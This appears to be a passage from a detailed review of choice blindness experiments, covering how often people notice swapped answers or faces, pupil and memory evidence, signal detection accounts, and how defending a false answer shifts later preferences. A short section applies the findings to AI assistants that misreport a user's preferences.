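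Nearly nine in ten of the New York participants planned to vote for Clinton, so the researchers repeated the study online with 498 people and altered five answers for 405 of them. This time participants corrected 41% of the alterations. Clinton and Trump supporters corrected about the same number, and 71% of Clinton supporters and 73% of Trump supporters went on to justify the false total.

The jump from 12% to 41% suggests that none of these rates is a fixed property of people. Strandberg and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. Websites often lose or garble data, whereas nobody expects a paper form to change. The online participants reviewed their answers silently, without having to defend them aloud. The website had also told them to recheck their answers, on the pretext that question order might have influenced them. And the election was only days away, so more of them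 may have made up their minds. Because the two studies differed in all of these ways, comparing them can't show which differences mattered.

Accepting a moderate total did not make people more moderate about the candidates themselves. In New York, participants rated the two candidates' competence on what was effectively a 100-point scale. The gap between the ratings was 53 points in the altered group, who had just explained how open-minded they were, and 48 in the control group. The online study also found no effect on overall preference, but its main comparison was weak because it averaged everyone's position on a single line from Trump to Clinton. Clinton supporters moving towards the middle would cancel out Trump supporters doing the same.

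These results fit the Argentine ones better than the Swedish ones. People readily adopt and defend a false answer about an issue or a trait, and even a false summary of a dozen such answers. But their choice between two candidates may depend largely on things the survey didn't cover, such as loyalty, dislike or lifelong voting habits.

### Which altered answers people correct

The experiments give little reason to trust the answers of people who follow politics closely more than other people's. In Sweden, people who rated themselves as politically engaged, or as certain of their political views in general, corrected no more of the altered answers than others did. Engagement made no detectable difference in Buenos Aires either. According to Strandberg, some participants over the years have been politicians or political commentators, and they too have missed alterations. The moral survey in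 the park was a partial exception, but only for current issues.

How people answered the particular question is more informative. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments, with 140 and 232 people, in which participants rated their confidence in each answer before the researchers altered any. Participants corrected about half of the alterations. They had been more confident in the answers they corrected (70 and 77 out of 100, on average) than in those they let stand (56 and 58). They also corrected more of their extreme answers, meaning those far from the midpoint. In the first experiment, they were most likely to correct answers that were both extreme and confident. In the second, extremity and confidence each independently made correction more likely. People who did well on three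 short reasoning puzzles with tempting wrong answers also corrected more.

Rieznik and colleagues measured participants' confidence after altering their answers. Participants changed about 85% of the altered answers in which they had little confidence and only about 5% of those in which they had a lot. Confidence in the original answer has the opposite relationship, with higher confidence going with more correction. The low ratings after the alteration were another sign that the answer looked wrong to participants, rather than a cause of the correction.

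The evidence for extremity is stronger than the evidence for confidence. In *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2019), Strandberg, Hall and colleagues tested 118 people, who corrected 58.4% of the alterations. Extremity clearly predicted which alterations they corrected, but a measure of commitment to each answer, which included confidence, did not clearly improve the prediction. Confident answers tend to be extreme, so the two effects are hard to separate in a study of this size. The study was also too small to rule out an effect of political involvement, since the estimate for involvement was about as large and as uncertain as the one for commitment.

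The same study helps separate the effect of how extreme an answer was from the effect of how far it was moved. In the moral survey, a reversal moved extreme answers further, so the two went together. This time, the software moved each answer to a random point on the opposite side of the scale, so the researchers could separate how extreme an answer had been from how far past the midpoint it landed. If only the size of the jump mattered, both distances should have had about equal effects. The effect of extremity was roughly three times as large, which suggests that people hold on to strong answers better.

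People often miss changes even to their strongest answers. In the study by Rieznik and colleagues, participants caught about 25% of alterations to their mildest answers and a little over 65% of alterations to their strongest, so they missed roughly a third of the latter. This is hard to square with the paper's statement that it is "almost impossible" to trick someone who agrees very strongly with a statement. The topic also mattered. Supporters of the governing party were better at catching changes to their answers on social programmes and the distribution of wealth, while opposition voters were better on corruption.

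People who correct an answer usually don't know what happened to it. In the 2019 study, a rater listened to the recordings and sorted the reasons participants gave for their corrections. In 37% of cases they said they had misread the question or the scale, in 34% they blamed the equipment, and in 29% they said they had changed their minds. Participants then marked a new answer, on average within ten points of their original one.

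## Whether people fail to notice a swapped answer or fail to mention it

The detection rates in these experiments do not include people who noticed a swap and kept quiet. Claim 1 is only that people often do not object, so it holds however many people did this. But the name "choice blindness" implies that people fail to notice the swap. The finding that they confabulate also depends on their not noticing, because a participant who knows she is holding the wrong photograph and makes up a reason anyway is playing along rather than sincerely giving a false reason.

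### Swapped photographs and widening pupils

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case that many people notice the swap. The researchers showed 41 people 30 pairs of colour photographs and asked which photograph in each pair had been rated more beautiful in a photography competition. On 16 trials, the computer then showed participants a photograph for five seconds as their choice, and they explained aloud why they had chosen it. On eight of those trials, it was the photograph they had rejected.

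Participants objected to 56.4% of the swaps during the task. Later the researchers told them about the swaps, gave them a sheet showing all 30 pairs in a new order, and asked them to mark the swapped ones. Participants had not expected this test, yet they marked 84% of the swapped pairs and only about 3% of the others. In total, they reported 92.1% of the swaps, either during the task or on the later test. They identified more than four in five of the swaps they had initially let pass.

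Ten of the 41 never objected during the task. They later identified an average of 6.7 of the eight swaps, about as many as everyone else. Nine of them said they had assumed the wrong photographs were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the photograph on the screen. One participant reacted to the first two swaps with remarks such as "Huh? I did not choose that", then defended the photograph anyway. Most of those who objected to some swaps but not others said they had thought they pressed the wrong key.

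The researchers also recorded participants' pupil size, because pupils widen when people are surprised. In the seconds before the explanation, pupils were wider on swapped trials than on ordinary ones, whether or not the participant went on to object. Using pupil size alone, the researchers could tell swapped trials from ordinary ones 65.5% of the time, compared with about 51% by guessing, but they could not tell which swaps a participant would report.

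### What the memory test can show

The researchers gave the memory test after revealing the swaps, which weakens this evidence because a participant could pass without having noticed anything earlier. He could look at a pair, see which photograph he liked better, remember explaining the other one, and work out that the computer must have swapped them. Grassi and colleagues accept that such inferences may have influenced the results. Participants also saw eight swaps, which gave them many chances to become suspicious and reinterpret what came before. Only 10 of the 41 participants objected to the first swap, while 31 identified it later, after seeing seven more.

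The answers people gave before the reveal are harder to dismiss. When the experimenter asked only whether they had noticed anything special, 30 of the 41 described the changed photographs. Some of those 30 had never objected during the task, including one who said the wrong picture had appeared "from time to time". So people do sometimes notice a swap without mentioning it at the time, but these answers don't show how often, because they cover the whole experiment and not each swap.

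Grassi and colleagues ran a second experiment with 23 people and black-and-white portraits of women, much closer to the material in the original face study. Participants reported 59.8% of the swaps at the time and 71.7% either then or later. They later identified only 29% of the swaps they had let pass, but this is weaker evidence for blindness than it seems, because they also identified only 53% of the swaps they had objected to out loud. They had forgotten which faces were involved, so the later test misses many swaps that people noticed.

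A rough calculation can allow for this forgetting. Suppose that people who noticed a swap but said nothing remembered it 53% of the time, the same rate as people who objected. Suppose also that people who didn't notice a swap marked the pair about 9% of the time, the rate at which participants wrongly marked ordinary pairs. The observed 29% would then mean that participants noticed a little under half of the swaps they let pass. The original face experiment relied on a similar test, so its total of 26% may be too low for the same reason.

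With faces, pupils widened even on swaps that participants neither reported nor identified later. Perhaps participants noticed these swaps and then forgot them. Or perhaps pupils respond to a mismatch that the person never becomes aware of, in which case wide pupils are poor evidence that someone noticed a swap and didn't mention it. The first experiment found no reliable widening on such swaps, but its analysis included only 16 of them, from 11 people, which is too few to settle the question. People in Argentina gave lower confidence ratings to altered answers they let stand, and this could be explained in the same two ways.

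It is also unclear how far these results apply to card tricks. Someone at a screen can blame the computer or a slip of the finger, but someone who has just watched a card slide across the table has strong evidence that it is the one they picked. Grassi and colleagues suggest that such a person may sense a mismatch, conclude that they misremembered, and accept the new face. They would have noticed a problem but then sincerely believed the false report, so neither "blind" nor "silent" describes them well.

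### The Lund group's reply

The Lund researchers have long argued that people's reactions at debriefing are evidence against their having noticed the swaps without mentioning them. Participants are often surprised to learn about the trick. Before they were told about it, most of those who missed every swap in the original experiment said that they would have noticed one, a belief that Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *The right face at the wrong place*, call "choice blindness blindness". Someone who had noticed the swaps would have little reason to say this, unless they were still being polite to the experimenter.

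Debriefings can mislead in the other direction too. In the first experiment by Grassi and colleagues, every participant said after the reveal that they had noticed the swaps. Some may not have wanted to admit that a computer had fooled them.

The group also cites evidence about personality. Vogel (2024), in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, lists several studies in which people who care more about making a good impression, or who go along more readily with others, were no more likely to let a swap pass without comment. Grassi and colleagues call the results of such studies mixed. People may also stay silent for reasons other than politeness, such as thinking they hit the wrong key, and a questionnaire about agreeableness would not identify those people.

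Better evidence comes from an experiment that removed the reason to keep quiet about a swap. *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks* (Vogel, Johansson and colleagues, 2022) reported that people still accept faces they did not choose, even when they know that swaps will occur and have been told to catch them. Vogel reports that in an online experiment of this kind with 200 people, those who had no warning missed 58% of the swaps and those looking for them missed 24%.

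People looking for swaps had no reason to play along, so the 24% is good evidence that some swaps escape notice. The other group wasn't looking, so it probably missed at least 24% too. The remaining 34 percentage points in that group could be swaps that people noticed but didn't mention, or swaps that people notice only when they are looking for them.

*The right face at the wrong place* tested whether people keep track of the face they chose. Its 80 participants chose between two faces by dragging a mouse cursor to the one they preferred, and could later press a button reading "I actually prefer the other face". They accepted 77% of the swaps when the computer switched the faces, but accepted the wrong face only 27% of the time when the computer pulled the cursor to it. In some trials, the computer pulled the cursor to the wrong side but then displayed the face the participant had wanted.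 Participants rejected that face in 59% of these trials, and were very confident in doing so.

Silent noticing can't explain that last result, because these people objected and were wrong about which face they had preferred. They seem to have relied much more on where the cursor went than on a memory of the face. Participants were also quite willing to press the button, which makes shyness a less likely reason for accepting the ordinary swaps. Shyness is still possible, though, because a runaway cursor is an obvious thing to complain about, whereas a person who objects to an ordinary swap has to trust their memory over the screen.

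The two sides disagree about what an earlier eye-tracking study from Lund found. According to Vogel, pupil size hardly differed between unreported swaps and ordinary trials, which is evidence against people noticing swaps without mentioning them. According to Grassi and colleagues, the same study found wider pupils on all swapped trials, including unreported ones, which the Lund researchers attributed to mental effort. The two sides disagree partly about how large a difference has to be to matter, and partly about what a wide pupil means.

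### Whether people still know their original answer

People may miss a swap because they have forgotten what they chose. Sagana and colleagues tested this with their altered ratings of how sympathetic a face looked. The 41% miss rate given earlier for this experiment comes from the paper's abstract and seems to be an error. According to the paper's results section, participants caught 107 of the 264 alterations (40.5%), so they missed about 59%.

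When participants later tried to recall their original ratings, they almost never gave the altered ones. They recalled the original number exactly for 46% of the altered ratings, the same share as for unaltered ratings. Allowing an error of one point raises this to 84.5%. Participants were slightly better at this when they had caught the alteration (52% exactly right, against 43%), but that difference could be due to chance.

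The alterations had some effect. Recalled ratings were off by an average of 0.53 points for altered faces and 0.27 for the others, and the errors tended to be in the direction of the alteration. Participants may also have rated each face afresh instead of remembering their earlier rating. If so, the experiment measured their current opinion rather than their memory, and it shows that the false rating had hardly changed that opinion.

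People who miss an alteration but accurately recall their original rating may have known about the change all along, or they may never have compared the rating on the screen with the one they remembered, because nothing prompted them to. Sagana and colleagues lean towards the second explanation and suspect a subtle failure of recognition, though they also suggest that people may persuade themselves to accept the answer they see.

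*Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2013 experiment by Petitmengin and colleagues in which participants detected 33% of swaps under the usual procedure and 80% with the help of an interview about how they had made the choice. The interview may have brought out knowledge that participants already had. It also directed their attention to the original choice, so it may have caused them to notice swaps that they would otherwise have missed.

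Only telling people that errors are possible may have less effect. Marchant and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which eyewitnesses picked someone out and then received a false record of their decision. Those warned about possible errors before they saw the record were not significantly more likely to detect the change than those warned afterwards.

### An experimenter who seems incompetent

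Marchant and colleagues suspected that participants trust the experimenter not to make mistakes, and tested what happens when that trust weakens. In their first experiment, 77 students chose between pairs of faces on a computer and clicked a button to give a reason, such as "Eyes" or "Nose". One button was labelled "I chose the other card". The computer swapped the faces on trials 7, 10 and 14.

After the eighth trial, some participants saw a fake Windows error and went to ask for help. An actor playing a researcher spent three minutes on the problem. For half of these participants he was confident and capable, and for the others he admitted he didn't really have the skills to fix it. A control group saw no error.

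Before the interruption, each group reported between 11% and 15% of the swaps. On the first swap after it, 44% of those who had met the incompetent researcher reported the swap, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one and 13% of the control group. By the last swap, the rates were 30%, 15% and 29%, in the same order, and the differences could have been due to chance. Meeting the competent researcher had made no difference compared with the control group, so people seem to assume competence unless they have reason to doubt it.

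The second experiment used 41 students and no error message. In the waiting room, the same actor posed as another participant and either praised the laboratory or criticized it. A quarter of the students who had heard the criticism reported the first swap, and none of the others did. The gap then narrowed and had almost disappeared by the third swap. In the third experiment, with 442 people online, the only cue was a welcome message that made the research team seem more or less experienced. It had a small effect on the first swap and no detectable effect after that.

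A researcher's incompetence could make participants check more carefully or make them more willing to trust their doubts and speak up, but it doesn't make two faces easier to tell apart. Even among participants with the best reason to be suspicious, fewer than half reported any given swap. It is also unclear why the effect fades. Marchant and colleagues suggest that people's experience of the task gradually outweighs their prior beliefs, and that participants who think little of the experimenters may lose interest.

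### A threshold for speaking up

Marchant and colleagues propose that each swap produces a noisy error signal, a sense that something is wrong, and that people report the swap only if the signal is strong enough. They borrow this idea from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate two influences on the detection rate. Sensitivity is how much stronger the signal is, on average, when there is a swap, and the threshold is how strong the signal must be before the person reports it.

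To estimate both, researchers need to know how often people report a swap that happened (hits) and how often they report one that didn't (false alarms). In its simplest form, the theory assumes that the signal varies around its average in a bell curve, with the same spread on swapped and ordinary trials. Sensitivity, written d′, is then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. The threshold, measured from the average signal on ordinary trials, is −z(false alarm rate).

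In the second experiment, the group that had heard good things about the laboratory reported 5 of 63 swaps, a hit rate of 7.9%, which gives a z of −1.41. They also pressed the button on 0.4% of ordinary trials, which gives a z of −2.65. Their sensitivity is therefore −1.41 + 2.65, or 1.24. The same calculation for the other group gives a similar sensitivity but a much lower threshold:

| What participants had heard about the laboratory | Swaps reported | False alarms | Threshold | Sensitivity (d′) |
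|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 5 of 63 (7.9%) | 0.4% | 2.65 | 1.24 |
| Incompetent | 12 of 60 (20%) | 2.9% | 1.90 | 1.05 |

On these figures, the group that distrusted the laboratory was no better at telling swapped trials from ordinary ones. They reported more swaps because they needed less of a signal to press the button, and they also raised more false alarms. The trusting group reported only one swap in 13, but they could detect more than that rate suggests. With their sensitivity of 1.24, someone who had to say which of two trials contained a swap would be right about 80% of the time.

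The example is only an illustration. It pools the answers of about 20 people in each group as if they all had the same threshold, but a few alert people and many oblivious ones could produce the same totals. The competent group's false alarm rate also appears to come from a single press in about 250 ordinary trials. One more press would have lowered the group's sensitivity to about 1.0, slightly below the other group's.

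The first experiment also fits the account less well. After the fake error, people who had met the incompetent researcher reported many more swaps, while false alarms stayed about equally rare in every group (1.5% to 2.5%). This suggests that they became better at spotting swaps, perhaps because they started paying attention, and did not just lower their threshold for reporting one, though there were again too few false alarms to be sure.

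Signal detection theory doesn't specify what a signal below the threshold is like. It could be a conscious suspicion that the person keeps to themselves, a faint unease, or something that never reaches awareness. Marchant and colleagues think their cues mainly changed how likely people thought an error was, but can't rule out that the cues changed how awkward it felt to report one. Still, the theory reconciles results that seem to conflict. People can retain some information about their real choice, as their pupils and recalled ratings suggest, and still accept a false one because they trust whoever shows it to them.

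The evidence indicates that people miss some swaps, even when they are looking for them, and notice others without saying so. How often each happens depends on how memorable the options are and how people explain the mismatch to themselves. No experiment has yet measured these rates for the original card trick.

### When a trusted AI system gets an answer wrong

Suppose an AI assistant tells a user that she prefers morning flights, when she had said evening ones, and she doesn't object. She may not have noticed, or she may have noticed and assumed that she mistyped or that there was a reason for the change. She hasn't agreed to morning flights in either case. Similarly, when researchers show paid annotators a choice they did not make and the annotators don't object, it is unclear whether they noticed the swap.

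The figures from the waiting-room experiment suggest how little an assistant can learn from a user's silence. Suppose one in ten of its statements about users' preferences is wrong, and users object as often as the students who trusted the laboratory did. They would stay silent after 92% of the wrong statements and 99.6% of the right ones. Silence would then lower the chance that a statement is wrong only from 10% to about 9.3%, while an objection would raise it to about 69%. Users may well keep better track of their travel plans than students do of strangers' faces, so the real numbers could be quite different. But an assistant would fit the evidence better if it treated every objection as important and silence as uninformative rather than as consent.

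If people trust software the way they trust experimenters, they will correct an assistant's mistakes less often when it seems more reliable. The remedy depends on why users stay silent. If a user didn't notice that the assistant had changed her answer, showing her original words next to its version would help. If she noticed but blamed herself, telling her that the assistant sometimes makes this kind of mistake would help more.

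## How defending a swapped answer changes later preferences

People can leave a false answer uncorrected without adopting it. When Sagana and colleagues asked participants for their original face ratings, they gave the altered ones only 3% of the time. Yet Swedish voters who accepted false answers about policy moved towards the coalition those answers favoured. To test claim 2, that accepting a misreported answer can change later preferences, researchers have to delay revealing the trick.

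The usual explanation for such a change is self-perception theory, which the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed in the 1960s. Bem argued that people often infer what they like from what they have done, just as they would for someone else. A man whose friend always orders fish concludes that the friend likes fish, and he may draw the same conclusion about himself from his own orders. Nisbett and Wilson made a similar proposal about the reasons people give, while Bem's theory concerns the preferences themselves. In a swapped trial, a woman who believes she chose a face should infer that she likes it, even though she chose the other one, and more so if she has just heard herself list its good points.

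### Why a change in liking after an ordinary choice proves little

Psychologists had believed since the 1950s that choosing something makes people like it more. In the standard experiment, participants rate items such as posters or music albums, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected item's rating tends to fall. Researchers add the rise and the fall together and call the total "spread". Dozens of experiments have found this effect.

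In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen pointed out that spread can appear when nobody's liking has changed. Ratings are imperfect, so someone who gives two posters the same rating may still like one of them more. Their choice tends to reveal which one, and the second rating may pick up the difference that the first one missed.

Suppose that 100 people rate posters A and B at 7 out of 10. In fact, half of them like A at 8 and B at 6, and the other half like B at 8 and A at 6, but the first ratings missed this. Their liking never changes, and their second ratings are accurate on average. When they have to choose, they take the poster they really prefer 80% of the time. The average second rating of the chosen posters is then

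0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6

and that of the rejected posters is 6.4. All of the posters started at 7, so the chosen ones have gained 0.6 points and the rejected ones have lost 0.6. That is a spread of 1.2 points, although nobody changed their mind.

Now suppose the experimenter tosses a coin to decide which poster each person will believe they chose. Half of the time it will be the one they like at 8, and half the one they like at 6, so if the belief has no effect, the "chosen" posters and the others will both average 7 at the second rating. This removes the false spread, so if people still rate the "chosen" posters higher, the belief must have had some effect. Swapping choices at random has the same advantage, as long as the researchers don't throw out trials afterwards depending on how people reacted.

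Chen and Risen found the same mistake in a study of four-year-olds by Egan, Santos and Bloom. Each child chose between two of three stickers that they seemed to like equally, and then between the rejected sticker and the third one. In the second choice, 37% picked the rejected sticker. The researchers compared this with 50% and concluded that rejecting a sticker had made the children like it less. But a child who prefers the chosen sticker (A) to the rejected one (B) must rank the three stickers ABC, ACB or CAB, and B ranks above the third sticker (C) in only one of those orders. If the children's preferences had stayed the same, about a third would have picked B.

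To show that the problem was real, Chen and Risen had 80 students rank 15 art prints twice and choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half of the students chose after the first ranking and half after the second. A choice can't affect a ranking that came before it, yet the chosen and rejected prints also moved apart in the rankings of students who chose last. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) reports that this experiment found no reliable effect of choosing beyond the spread seen in that group. In a second experiment, where the choice mattered more to participants, the additional effect narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

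Chen and Risen also offered a mathematical proof that the false spread is always positive, but Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that it can be negative when the two items' first ratings are far apart. Chance has probably exaggerated a large gap, so the gap tends to shrink at the second rating. Since most people choose the item they rated higher, they then seem to like the chosen item less relative to the rejected one. Alós-Ferrer and Shi did prove that the spread is positive when the first ratings are equal, as in the poster example, and they agree that researchers should abandon the old design.

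Choosing probably has some effect of its own. Izuma and Murayama pooled four studies that dealt with the problem and put the effect at 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier summary of the older research. Some of the better studies use blind choices, in which people believe they are choosing but can't see the options. In one, Sharot and colleagues flashed nonsense strings on a screen for two milliseconds, told participants the strings were names of holiday destinations, and asked them to pick one. Participants later gave higher ratings to the destinations they thought they had picked. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* reports the same result for faces, but *Relation between choice-induced preference change and depression* reports no change for pictures of landscapes. Believing you made a choice may be enough to change what you like, but the effect in these experiments is small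 and doesn't always appear.

### Choosing between the same faces again

Swapped trials produce a larger effect, perhaps because people think they are defending a real decision. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues repeated the card trick with 40 people, each of whom saw 15 pairs of faces. Participants explained six of their choices, three of which the experimenter had swapped. After each explanation, they rated the face in their hand and then the other one from 1 to 10. They then went through all the pairs again without swaps and finally rated each face on its own, in random order.

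Participants chose the same face again 93% of the time when the experimenter had not swapped the faces, but only 57% of the time after a swap. The 57% includes the third of swaps that participants reported at some point. For the swaps they never reported, the figure was 44%, so they chose the face they had originally rejected more often than not. In the final ratings, participants rated their original choice 1.2 points higher than the other face after ordinary trials, but only 0.2 points higher after swaps. Most of this change came from higher ratings for the face that participants wrongly believed they had chosen.

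Johansson and colleagues answered Chen and Risen's objection by regrouping the trials according to whether participants had ended up holding the left or the right face. Because the swaps were random, this was random too, whatever people really preferred. Participants who had held the left face later rated it 0.9 points above the right one, while those who had held the right face rated it 0.1 points above the left. A difference of a whole point is hard to put down to noisy ratings. (The analysis treats 240 choices by 40 people as if they were independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.)

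Participants also spent longer looking at the face they were defending, and people tend to like things more when they have seen more of them. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore openly handed some participants the face they had rejected and asked them to look at it for ten seconds. These participants chose their original face again 78% of the time, compared with 62% for those who had defended a swapped face. Longer viewing may explain part of the effect, though Johansson and colleagues conclude that it can't be the mechanism. When handed faces they had really chosen, the viewing group stuck with their choice 88% of the time and the defending group 83%. Viewing a rejected face therefore lowered consistency by 10 percentage points, and defending one lowered it by about 22. With only 20 people in each group, a rough calculation suggests that the difference between these drops could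 be due to chance.

Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, also noted that participants in the first experiment always rated the "chosen" face before the other one, immediately after defending it. They may have given the first face a high rating out of habit and then stuck to it. This makes the ratings in the first experiment less convincing, but it can't be the whole explanation, since participants in the second experiment gave no ratings and still changed many of their choices.

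Taya and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving all the ratings until the end. They showed 32 people in Singapore 20 pairs of faces. On ten trials, participants only chose a face. On five, they then saw the chosen face again and typed an explanation for their choice, and on the other five they did the same with the face they had rejected. About six minutes later, they rated every face separately in random order, and 25 of them rated the faces again online after an average of 16 days. The table shows how much higher participants rated the face they originally chose than the one they rejected, in standard deviations.

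| After choosing, participants... | Minutes later | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| did nothing more | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| explained their real choice | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| explained a swapped face | 0.38 | 0.55 |

After defending the wrong face, people on average still preferred the face they had first picked, but by a smaller margin. Two weeks later, the differences between the three kinds of trial had disappeared. A small effect could have gone unnoticed in a group of 25 people, but no effect close to the original size remained.

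People may have forgotten which faces they had defended. They had no reason to think about these strangers again, and nothing in their lives depended on whom they had found attractive. Political opinions might last longer, and might also be harder to change, because people keep coming across the same issues in the news and in conversation.

### Political answers a week later

Strandberg and colleagues tested this by waiting a week before telling participants about the trick. In their first experiment, 140 people at Lund University used a tablet to rate 12 statements about health care, education and the environment, such as whether the state should take over schools from local authorities. The experimenter then went through four of the answers with each participant. The software had moved two of the four across the midpoint of the 100-point scale, to a random position between 15 and 35 or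 between 65 and 85. All participants read the statements aloud and said whether they agreed and how strongly. Half also had to explain why.

A few minutes later, participants filled in a paper questionnaire that included the same four statements, and about a week later they filled in another. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 232 people. Participants accepted 51.6% of the alterations in the first experiment and 49.6% in the second. The next table shows how many later answers were on the opposite side of the midpoint from the original answers.

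| Original answer | Experiment 1, minutes later | Experiment 1, a week later | Experiment 2, minutes later | Experiment 2, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered, and participant accepted it | 73% | 41% | 67% | 47% |
| Altered, and participant corrected it | 10% | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| Not altered | 11% | 12% | 13% | 17% |

A week after a single conversation about a false answer, people had switched sides on the issue in more than two out of five cases. They spent that week with their usual friends and news sources, and nobody reminded them of the false answer. Their unaltered answers barely changed on average, which suggests that most of them had a view to begin with.

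However, participants tended to correct their extreme and confident answers, so the ones they accepted were weaker on average. Only a small shift is needed to move a weak answer across the midpoint.

The software, by contrast, picked the answers to alter at random. As a group, the altered answers, including those that participants corrected, should therefore have been as strong as the unaltered ones, so comparing the two groups is the fairer test. The figures below show how much further the altered answers moved than the unaltered ones, from the original answer towards the opposite side of a 100 mm line.

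| Comparison | Experiment 1, minutes later | Experiment 1, a week later | Experiment 2, minutes later | Experiment 2, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All altered answers against unaltered ones | 12.8 mm | 4.6 mm | 12.1 mm | 7.3 mm |
| Accepted answers against corrected ones | 21.6 mm | 13.3 mm | 20.9 mm | 13.8 mm |

The figures in the top row are smaller partly because participants corrected about half of the altered answers in that comparison within a minute or so. To see how much selection matters, suppose that altering an answer had no effect if the participant corrected it. The whole effect in the top row would then come from the half that participants accepted, and among those it would be about twice as large, at 25 mm initially and 9 mm after a week in the first experiment, and 24 mm and 15 mm in the second.

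By this estimate, comparing accepted with corrected answers overstates the lasting effect in the first experiment (13.3 mm instead of 9 mm) but not in the second. Selection therefore doesn't explain most of the change. The estimate may be slightly too high, because altering an answer seems to have had a small effect even on some people who corrected it.

If someone has already accepted a false report of their opinion, it may well move their answer by 10 to 15 points for at least a week. If we don't yet know whether they will accept it, the best guess is a shift of about 5 to 7 points after a week. Strandberg and colleagues compare their results for accepted answers with a well-known study by Broockman and Kalla, in which a ten-minute doorstep conversation shifted attitudes towards transgender people by around 10 points. The average effect across all altered answers, accepted or not, was smaller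 than that of the conversation, but still large for something that took a minute or two and involved no arguments from anyone else.

The participants were mostly young people on a university campus, and the statements were about specific policies. The experiments don't show whether the same trick would have a lasting effect on older people, or on opinions that are part of someone's political identity. Nobody followed the participants for longer than a week, and the effect had shrunk considerably by then.

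### Whether giving reasons makes the change larger

Self-perception theory predicts that people who explain a false answer will move further towards it than people who only read it out, because they have heard themselves argue for it. Among participants who accepted the false answer, those who had given reasons for it did move further. When they answered again a few minutes later, the difference was 9.6 mm in the first experiment and 10.5 mm in the second. Strandberg and colleagues treat this as one of their main findings.

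The researchers chose at random who had to give reasons, but they did not control who accepted the alterations. People who had to explain their answers corrected more of the alterations, 53% against 44% in the first experiment and 56% against 46% in the second. Trying to defend an answer apparently helps some people realise that it isn't theirs. Those who still accepted an altered answer after defending it may have had preferences that were unusually easy to change.

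When all altered answers are included, the effect of giving reasons shrinks to about 3 mm in both experiments and could be due to chance (p = 0.23 and p = 0.085). Asking for reasons seems to have prompted more corrections but also to have coincided with larger shifts among people who didn't correct their answers, so the two results partly cancelled out.

Selection probably doesn't account for all of the difference among accepted answers. In the first experiment, when people gave no reasons, accepted answers moved about 17 mm further than corrected ones. If the people who corrected their answers because they were asked for reasons would otherwise have accepted them without moving at all, leaving them out would raise the average among the others from 17 to about 20 mm. That increase is only a third of the observed difference. The remainder may be a real effect of giving reasons, but the experiments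 can't establish it.

In the second experiment, participants spent between 36 and 255 seconds on their explanations. Among the accepted answers, the time spent made no detectable difference to how far people moved, although longer arguments might be expected to move people further if they persuade themselves by arguing. Among the corrected answers, people who had taken longer moved slightly more towards the false answer. Strandberg and colleagues noticed informally that these participants often began to defend the false position and then backed out. A few sentences of argument could therefore have an effect even when the person withdraws them. Or perhaps people who were less sure of their opinion took longer to object and were also easier to move.

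The face experiments by Johansson and colleagues also can't separate the effect of believing in a choice from the effect of defending it, because everyone who accepted a swapped face as their choice then explained it. In the political experiments, participants who only read out a false answer and accepted it still shifted their views by a large amount, so giving reasons isn't necessary for a shift.

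### Self-perception and its rivals

Cognitive dissonance is the older explanation for why people's liking changes after a choice. According to this theory, people feel uncomfortable when their choices clash with their likes, so they adjust their likes to remove the discomfort. Someone who thinks she chose a face but notices features she dislikes may decide that the face is attractive after all.

Johansson and colleagues admit that the two theories make almost identical predictions. They prefer self-perception mainly because of an eye-tracking study from their laboratory. They read it as showing that participants' pupils were no wider when a swap went unreported, which suggests to them that participants felt no conflict. Researchers still dispute that result, so the evidence that people change their preferences without discomfort is weak.

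Strandberg and colleagues suggest a more specific version of self-perception, in which people infer their opinion from both what remains of their original view and the answer they saw on the tablet. If they gave both equal weight, their new answer should fall about halfway between the two. In the first experiment, the average original answer was 23 mm from the midpoint and the average false one was about 25 mm on the other side, a gap of about 48 mm. When people accepted the false answer, their new answer moved about 24 mm toward it within minutes. A week later, their answers had moved much of the way back, as they would if people gradually forgot the false answer but kept their reasons for the original view.

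On this account, people who accept a false answer are being fairly sensible, since they have no reason to doubt the record. It also means that their answers can change without anything deeper changing. Participants may have remembered that they "agreed" with the policy and repeated that answer to save effort, or to stay consistent with what they had told the experimenter. The follow-up measures were all more ratings or choices of the same kind. Nobody checked whether participants signed a petition or argued for their new position with friends.

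Experiments with witnesses show that a false record can change people's later answers even when the questions aren't about preferences. Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017), in *Self-delivered misinformation*, showed 54 people a short film of a kidnapping, altered three of their answers about it, and asked them to justify the false versions. Most of those who accepted a false answer later changed their account of the film to match. A change in preference can't explain a new answer about whether the kidnapper wore glasses, so these people must have treated the false answer as evidence of what they had seen, or repeated it for consistency.

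Such effects don't always occur. Stille and colleagues describe a study by Sagana and colleagues in which people picked a suspect from a line-up, received a false record of their choice, and chose again 24 hours later. Only 2 of the 37 people changed their choice, and neither chose the person in the false record. In a similar experiment by Cochran and colleagues, 54% of those who had missed the alteration later picked someone else, and more than half of them picked the person in the record. People in the Sagana study had noticed nearly all the alterations, which may be why the false records had so little effect on their later choices.

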